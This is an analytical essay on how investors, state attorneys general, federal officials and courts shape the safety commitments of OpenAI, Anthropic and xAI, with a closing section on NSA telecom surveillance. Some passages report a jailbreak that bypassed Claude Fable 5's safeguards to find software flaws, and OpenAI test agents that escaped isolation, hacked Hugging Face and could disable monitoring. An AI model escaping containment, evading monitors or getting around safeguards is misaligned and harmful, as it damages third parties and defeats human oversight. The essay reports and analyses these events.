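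In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not convert to an ordinary for-profit structure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a further investment of up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That potential loss of $20 billion was a hundred times the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract.

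OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025, the company said the nonprofit would instead control the new public benefit corporation. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

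A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations also objected, and in April they petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions", ten days after the company agreed to keep nonprofit control. But Jennings and Bonta had much more leverage than the petitioners. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. A lawsuit by either state could also easily have delayed the conversion past SoftBank's deadline.

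OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025, nine weeks before that deadline. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the business, and investors got ordinary shares with uncapped returns. SoftBank finished paying in December. OpenAI's investors evidently cared more about the cap than about who appointed the directors, so it could probably have offered to keep nonprofit control from the start.

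OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case so far of political risk protecting a safety line. The company had promised that a nonprofit would govern it. Its funding terms gave it a reason to weaken that promise, but two state officials made weakening it riskier than keeping it.

### What the attorneys general required

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two. In terms of the earlier model, directors must ignore the whole cost side of the inequality.

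OpenAI's directors could still take revenue into account. The company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a director may sincerely believe that this requires staying ahead of rivals, which takes money.

The conditions also protect the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can demand stronger safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the same information as directors. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the committee's powers and the mission-only rule "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

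Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so to intervene, the committee has to oppose a decision that management has already made. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is slightly unfair, since the nonprofit did once fire the chief executive, but the way that ended is unlikely to encourage later boards to try it.

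The states required only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the company's. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

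The OpenAI Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but the memorandum gives him no veto, and the foundation's board still decides whether to surrender its controlling shares. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* cites experts who saw many ways for the business to end up in charge.

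One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure hurt its share price in a public offering, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the states to modify the agreement. Such a request would put more pressure on the attorneys general than the original negotiation did, because they would have to defend conditions that were visibly costing investors money.

State officials also have interests besides safety. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state. A future attorney general who cared more about growth could use the regular meetings with OpenAI to ask for less caution, though the mission-only rule would give OpenAI's directors a reason to refuse.

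### "Safely" and the Musk lawsuit

In earlier tax filings, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it dropped "safely" and the words about financial return, and described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

This probably changed no legal duty, though it looks like quiet revision. The binding mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which California's memorandum leaves unchanged, and Delaware describes that mission as including the safe development of the technology. The new wording is also close to what OpenAI has said elsewhere since 2018. OpenAI might still have been expected to notice which word it was deleting, because it was negotiating with two states over its commitment to safety.

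Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose for profit. A federal judge refused in March 2025 to stop OpenAI's for-profit conversion before trial. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the case ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk also owned a competitor, so he was poorly placed to represent the public's interest in the charity.

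### How Anthropic divided control

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. The Trust was originally designed to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

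The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the three remaining directors. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, and issuing more of them cannot dilute the founders' majority. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold shares with no general vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that one class of investors had elected its own director before the public offering.

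Anthropic's founders vote their shares as a group. If most of them cannot agree, the group's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders, so public shareholders would decide the outcome. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have been in the holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

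The trust's share has no expiry date, but its powers are not permanent. Under the charter in force before the offering, converting that share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes of stock. The separate agreement that governs the trust was not public. Fortune reported that the older arrangements allowed a supermajority of investors to end the trust.

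The offering also gave employees some control. Anthropic created Class E shares for staff other than the founders. These shares carry votes only on limited matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees can restrain the founders only while a good part of the staff agrees with the trustees. Employees who joined for the company's safety mission might well side with the trustees, but most employees also own stock, which could give them a financial reason not to.

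The trust can also lose its board majority through a vacancy. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was empty, so its directors held three of the six filled seats, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

The trustees do not decide whether to accept a military contract or release a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They exert influence mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) adds that the trust can block some major decisions. That article appeared four days before the S-1, when Anthropic had not yet disclosed the terms of this power. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas scholar who analyzed the rehearing request, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen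 nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gives the board the decision to release a dangerous model.

The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. They seem well qualified to notice if the chief executive misleads his board, but less qualified to judge whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

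No public official can enforce Anthropic's promises the way Jennings and Bonta can enforce OpenAI's, because Anthropic was never a charity. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Two percent of Anthropic was worth about $19 billion in May, so its listing made such a suit much easier to bring. But the duty covers shareholders' profits as well as the public purpose, so the first shareholder to sue might complain that Anthropic was too cautious.

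### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a status similar to Anthropic's. By May 9, 2024, the company had dropped that status without announcing the change. CNBC revealed this in August 2025, based on state records.

The timing was awkward because Musk had first sued OpenAI over its pursuit of profit about ten weeks before xAI's status ended. There is no sign of political pressure. Joe Biden was president, no official is known to have asked for the change, and the status had little to do with anything a government wanted from xAI. Musk may have found the status inconvenient. In terms of the earlier model, the change was unlikely to be discovered, and it put little of xAI's reputation at stake because few people had bought Grok or joined xAI for its legal form.

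Now that xAI belongs to SpaceX, the three companies have quite different arrangements:

| | Who picks the directors | What could end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's board gives up its controlling shares, after notifying California |
| Anthropic | The trust picks four and the founders can decide the other three | Founders leave, or enough of the other parties agree to change the trust's powers |
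| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX, which Musk controls | Musk's decision |

### Whether insulation protects a safety line

Anthropic's founders wanted their extra votes partly to insulate themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The argument is that if shareholders cannot replace the people who set a safety line, those people can keep it at the shareholders' expense.

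Insulation from shareholders protects a safety line only if the people in control want to keep it, and the evidence from other companies is discouraging. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a majority at Google's parent company. Both companies dropped their published limits on military work, although no other shareholders could have forced them to.

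Anthropic's record doesn't settle whether control of the company affects its willingness to hold safety lines. It refused the Pentagon nine months before the founders received their special share, and no trustee is known to have objected when it dropped its pause commitment. The November pause is the first costly safety decision under the new structure, but investors had not had time to oppose it.

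Founders with a majority of the votes still care about the share price, though they may accept a fall more readily than a pension fund would. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. All have pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost each of them about $400 million.

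Anthropic also depends on some of the companies that own it. Google can still provide up to $10 billion in financing if conditions are met, and about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases falls due in the twelve months from the end of September. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, though he has no evidence that any of them has used these rights to pressure Anthropic. A supplier that needed to please the government could do so without casting a shareholder vote.

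Insulating the board hardly helps against a government order. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June, it did not matter who elected the directors. It would not matter under a Defense Production Act order either.

Concentrated control may make some kinds of political pressure easier. An official can investigate or publicly attack seven founders, which he could not do to hundreds of thousands of shareholders. Four of the seven can decide how the founders' share votes, and a majority of the trustees can change most of the board over time. Lichtenberg reports that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. Officials could end that advisory role far more easily than they could win a shareholder vote. Nobody has reported pressure on a trustee, and trustees may also be hard to frighten, since some, like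 Bernanke, have dealt with angrier politicians than most technology executives have.

A company with widely spread ownership would probably do worse in a long dispute with the government. Its investors could replace the chief executive with someone more agreeable, and officials would have good reason to encourage them. At Anthropic, officials would need to persuade the directors the trust elects. So the structure protects the company fairly well when the government applies pressure through frightened shareholders, but poorly when it acts directly on the company or the few people who run it.

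### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

If a few people control a company, its staff may be the only others who know when it breaks a promise. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

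The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

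Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has good reasons to control what information leaves the company, since details of its models could help thieves or competitors, and a researcher who believes a risk is urgent may tell an evaluator more than the rules allow. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have fired someone who broke the same rules for a less awkward reason. The best evidence would be a comparison with how it treated other leaks, which only OpenAI could provide.

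The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An employee who is unsure which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired is safer saying less. Evaluators such as METR rely on what employees tell them, so they would know less about the company's models. The researchers' fear of a chilling effect is plausible, but they had just lost their jobs and are not neutral witnesses to how their former colleagues feel.

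OpenAI's employees had far more power in 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless Altman came back. They acted together, and many were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company's survival. Three safety employees cannot make a similar threat. Staff can evidently overrule a board when their financial interests align with the chief executive's, but that is little help to someone who wants to delay a product.

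The conditions set by the attorneys general do little to protect such employees. California's memorandum gives the safety committee power over models and the company's safety practices but does not protect staff who raise concerns. SB 53 protects some safety employees who report serious dangers to state or federal officials or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to an outside evaluator like METR.

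## Governments that punish too little caution

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for putting too many limits on its model. In June 2026, another part of the U.S. government forced the company to withdraw two models because officials thought one had too few limits. In November, California sued OpenAI over weak safeguards. Penalties for weak safeguards give developers a reason to be more careful, but they do not always reward the precautions that most improve safety.

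### Amazon's finding about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable, but its classifiers blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some that were probably harmless. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

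By June 11, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, that let them use Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. They told Anthropic. That day Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned the finding and that the officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did, but added that every leading developer's models worried him. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

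Amazon's motives are unclear. One analyst told Roytburg that Amazon, as a competitor, would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". But Amazon's stake in Anthropic had produced more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter, so sabotage would have been expensive. Amazon was also a government supplier and might have been in trouble if officials later learned that it knew about the flaw and kept quiet.

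Anthropic and the government give different accounts of June 12. Anthropic's source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. IAPP reported that a senior official told Politico the administration had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, still a White House adviser, said that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

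At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

### Whether the finding justified the order

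In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

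Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside specialists mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Dozens of security executives signed a letter, organized by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, that described the capability as a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One signatory, Chris Wysopal of Veracode, told Roytburg that the usual response to a jailbreak is to inform the company and let it fix the problem. He added that withdrawing such models hurts defenders as well as attackers.

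The government had a better case than the finding alone suggests. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so Fable's safety depended on its safeguards. An official who heard about a bypass within three days of the launch could reasonably wonder how many other bypasses existed. Officials also distrusted how Anthropic shared Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

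According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon dispute contributed. Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day" proved he had been right to expel Anthropic. Jassy had warned about all the leading developers, but only Anthropic received an order. An official told Axios that no other model had yet reached Mythos's level. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its own new model, which suggests that officials' security concerns were genuine. But past hostility could partly explain why Anthropic was given a 90-minute deadline when OpenAI received only a request.

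### What Anthropic changed

On June 26 Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon described more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the classifier made the model slightly worse for customers while adding very little public safety.

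Anthropic's promises to the government probably matter more. It said it would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. Early access lets government testers look for bypasses before a model is released, while there is still time to fix them. But Anthropic had already cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, and it did not say which of these promises were new.

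Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. They would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June finding would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have argued about something more specific than whether the threat was serious.

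### How export law can reach a hosted model

American export rules cover information as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, without first publishing a rule, by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. The department's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

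Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern. But it says nobody had previously used these grounds to require licenses for every foreigner in the world.

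The government's argument is weakest where it treats using a model as exporting it. A customer sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacks that power now.

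The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this to Claude. In response, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rules do not treat sharing the runnable version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

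The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was less critical of the government, writing in Lawfare before the letter became public that its legal basis was at least plausible on its face, unlike that of the supply-chain designation. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, officials can use the same legal theory again without knowing whether it is lawful, and the next developer will have to decide within hours whether to obey.

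### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose trusted partners to get the models early. The order stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

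OpenAI was the next to release a major model. It had not planned to restrict GPT-5.6, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. But on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news". According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration cleared a general release.

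*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which rarely agrees with the Center about regulation, reached much the same conclusion, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Kessler's testimony to Congress gives this conclusion some support, since he said companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

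The effect can fairly be called licensing, but an ordinary license comes with published standards and usually a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. The arrangement may be informal partly for legal reasons. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system with no basis in statute. A request is much harder to challenge because a company that agrees to it has no order to take to court.

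Some form of review may still be reasonable. A model that finds unknown flaws in banking or power systems could do damage before Congress passed a law, and a few weeks' delay gives the operators of those systems time to fix them. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits on presidential power. An administration that can approve models privately could ask for political favors in return without anyone outside knowing.

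The limited release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the June order made another developer more cautious. OpenAI accepted this unplanned limit two weeks after its rival lost two models in one evening. It might have agreed anyway, since it was already discussing the model with officials. The caution lasted only about 12 days, and OpenAI did not adopt a lasting limit.

### California's suit against OpenAI

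In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

Bonta, the attorney general who had attached safety conditions to OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, sued the company and its foundation on November 16 under two legal theories. The first is deception under California's Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that developing such models without the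 necessary safeguards puts the public and critical infrastructure at risk. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the competition law. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents against both defendants would bring a penalty of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while counting a million misled customers would bring one of $5 billion.

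OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic made a similar complaint about unequal treatment in June, but OpenAI's is weaker because its agents had broken into another company's systems, whereas Anthropic was punished over something that a user might do.

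On August 26, OpenAI announced its first repairs: stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Bonta did not announce his investigation until September, so the suit did not cause these repairs. The attack itself is enough to explain them, though OpenAI may also have expected legal trouble.

Bonta's case could affect how much developers disclose. He cites OpenAI's reports that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing such research is dangerous. But Bonta also attacks the gap between 80 incidents and 27, so a developer that publishes only some of its failures is at risk too. The safest choices are to disclose nearly everything or to say very little about safety, and saying little is easier.

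### Fines for breaking one's own promises

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

A fine makes a specific promise a little more believable, because the developer has to pay for breaking it. It also makes vague promises more attractive to the developer, because the state has to prove a breach. Suppose a framework contains ten specific promises, the developer has a 20% chance of breaking each one in a given year, and the state can prove half of the breaches. If the fine is $1 million per proven breach, expected fines are $1 million a year. If the developer rewrites the promises with words like "may" and "as appropriate", so that the state can prove only one breach in twenty, expected fines fall to $100,000 a year.

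At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes, so a saving of $900,000 is tiny, and the fine alone should have little effect on either credibility or wording. But an official finding that a company broke its safety promises could frighten customers and help other people sue, and a broken promise is useful evidence in a deception case like Bonta's. These larger risks strengthen both incentives.

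The evidence does not show which incentive is stronger. Developers were writing vaguely before the fines existed. xAI softened its framework a month before SB 53 became law, though its lawyers could have anticipated the bill. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 came after the law took effect. It replaced promises with nonbinding goals, as a developer worried about fines would do, but it also set a schedule for publishing Risk Reports, which outsiders can easily check. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite seven months before the law passed, so the fines cannot have prompted it.

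A better test would be to rescore every framework using the criteria Stelling and colleagues applied in 2025. If fines encourage vagueness, developers covered by SB 53 should have softened their wording more than other developers.

The law does make it harder for developers to revise their frameworks quietly, since they must publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days. This requirement helps only if the justification is informative, and a company can usually find a respectable reason to soften the wording.

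The European Union deals with vagueness more directly than California, which largely lets developers choose what they will be held to. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk, as Stelling and colleagues explain. A framework full of phrases like "as appropriate" could fail those criteria even if the company followed it perfectly.

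The code also has weaknesses, since developers do not have to sign it and a framework written for regulators need not tell the public much. The two laws could work better together than either does alone. If a developer used the same document for both, the European criteria would require it to be specific, and California could fine the developer for not following it. But a developer could avoid this by giving EU regulators a detailed framework and publishing a less detailed one in California.

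### When governments want opposite things

A developer may face one official who punishes restrictions and another who punishes laxity. It can often satisfy both by selling different versions of its model, with strict filters for the public and most of them removed for the military. Anthropic was already doing some of this with Claude Gov, and OpenAI and Google have separate terms for the Pentagon. The two pressures therefore encourage developers to be stricter with ordinary users and more lenient with the state, rather than cancelling out. This is a poor result for anyone whose main worry is government surveillance.

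Separate versions do not always solve the problem. In June Anthropic satisfied the Commerce Department with a classifier that blocks more harmless requests, and in September the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals to government users against the company. Some precautions, such as how a developer tests its agents, also cannot vary by customer. If two governments make incompatible demands about these precautions, the company will probably obey whichever can hurt it more quickly.

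The government that can cost a developer the most is usually the one with discretionary power. At its late May pace, Anthropic would have earned about $2.3 billion during the 18 days its new models were offline. It lost only a fraction of this because it kept selling older models, but even a 1% loss would be $23 million, or 23 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

| Measure | What brings a penalty | What the developer knows beforehand | Cheapest protection |
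|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Officials think a model is a security threat | Very little | Good relations with officials |
| California's suit | Misleading claims or danger to the public | Broad legal standards | Saying less, though this does not answer the nuisance claim |
| SB 53 | Breaking its own framework | Its own wording | Vaguer promises |
| EU code of practice | Falling short of set criteria | The criteria | Not signing, and showing compliance some other way |

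Even a large penalty gives a developer little reason to build good safeguards if they do little to reduce its chance of being punished. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $500 million. Under a clear rule, good safeguards might cut the chance of a shutdown from 40% to 5%, which makes them worth up to $175 million to the company. If officials decide case by case, the same safeguards might cut the chance only from 40% to 30%, because much depends on who calls the White House and how the conversation goes. That makes them worth only $50 million. If the safeguards cost $100 million, the developer would build them under the clear rule but not under the discretionary system, even though it is more likely to be punished under the discretionary system.

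Anthropic's experience resembles the second case. It doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before Fable's launch, and the government still forced the model offline within four days. Another developer might reasonably respond by spending less on classifiers and more on hiring people with ties to the treasury secretary.

Discretion has advantages when technology changes quickly. Nobody had written a rule for a jailbreak of this kind, and a fixed rule encourages companies to do only what it requires. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress could give officials an emergency power to stop a release for a limited time, and require them to publish their criteria and defend the decision in court. Developers would then know which precautions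 were likely to protect them. Under the unpublished framework, a developer may know what officials have privately asked of it, but the public cannot tell whether it has agreed to be safer or only to do what officials want.

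## Telephone and internet companies under surveillance orders

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, secretly asked American telephone companies for records of their customers' calls. The records listed who had called whom, but not what the callers said. USA Today (2006) revealed the program in May 2006, reporting that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth were supplying records under contract and that Qwest, a Denver company with 14 million local customers, had refused.

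For decades, phone companies had required a court order before giving anyone's calling records to the police. The Communications Act supported this policy, because it prohibits carriers from disclosing whom their customers call.

### What Qwest refused

Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take its request to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret. According to USA Today's sources, NSA officials declined because the court "might not agree with them", and they also refused to get a letter from the attorney general's office. They told Qwest that it was the only large carrier holding out and that refusing could compromise national security. They also suggested that it might lose future classified work. Qwest ended the talks in late 2004.

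These sources were anonymous. A columnist quoted by Talking Biz News guessed that one of them was Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, who was in legal trouble and had good reason to want to look principled. Seven weeks after its first report, USA Today said it could not confirm that BellSouth or Verizon had contracted to provide the records, according to CBS News' *USA Today Revisits, Slightly Revises, Telephone Database Story*. Members of Congress briefed by officials said that AT&T took part and BellSouth did not. Three said that Verizon did not take part but its subsidiary MCI did, as the ACLU's *Lawmakers Confirm NSA Spying Program* (2006) noted.

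A secret draft report by the NSA's inspector general (2009), which became public in June 2013, gives a more detailed account but identifies companies only by letter. Three of them agreed to help within days of the NSA's first approach in October 2001, and two had already called to ask "what can we do to help?" Together the three gave the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. According to the draft, officials told companies that participation was voluntary. One internet provider declined because it feared lawsuits. At another company, the general counsel wanted outside legal advice, and the NSA dropped the request rather than let more people learn of the program.

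The draft also describes a "Company E", whose chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records for security at the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but whose general counsel eventually decided against helping. *Olympic Fact-Checking of the NSA*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, presumes that Company E is Qwest. It also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Qwest had arranged with the FBI and the NSA to monitor all email and text messages around Salt Lake City during the Games. If both accounts are right, Qwest cooperated more than its reputation suggests, and BellSouth and perhaps Verizon cooperated less than theirs suggest.

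Qwest's lawyers had good reason to doubt the program, though perhaps not the part Qwest had been asked to join. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of internet records violated surveillance law, and President Bush ended it within weeks. The same lawyers found the collection of call records legally supportable, and the surveillance court approved a version of it in May 2006.

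### Nacchio's claim of retaliation

Nacchio ran Qwest until June 2002. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he said that at a meeting on February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, the NSA asked him for something he thought was illegal. He claimed that the agency punished him for refusing by giving a contract to other companies that July. Nakashima and Eggen's *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* reported that the lost contract was worth $200 million. CBS News' *Was Qwest Punished For Not Spying?* cited a figure of $100 million for the project discussed at the February meeting, and ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) described contracts worth billions. According to emptywheel, Nacchio also claimed that the government prosecuted him for not cooperating.

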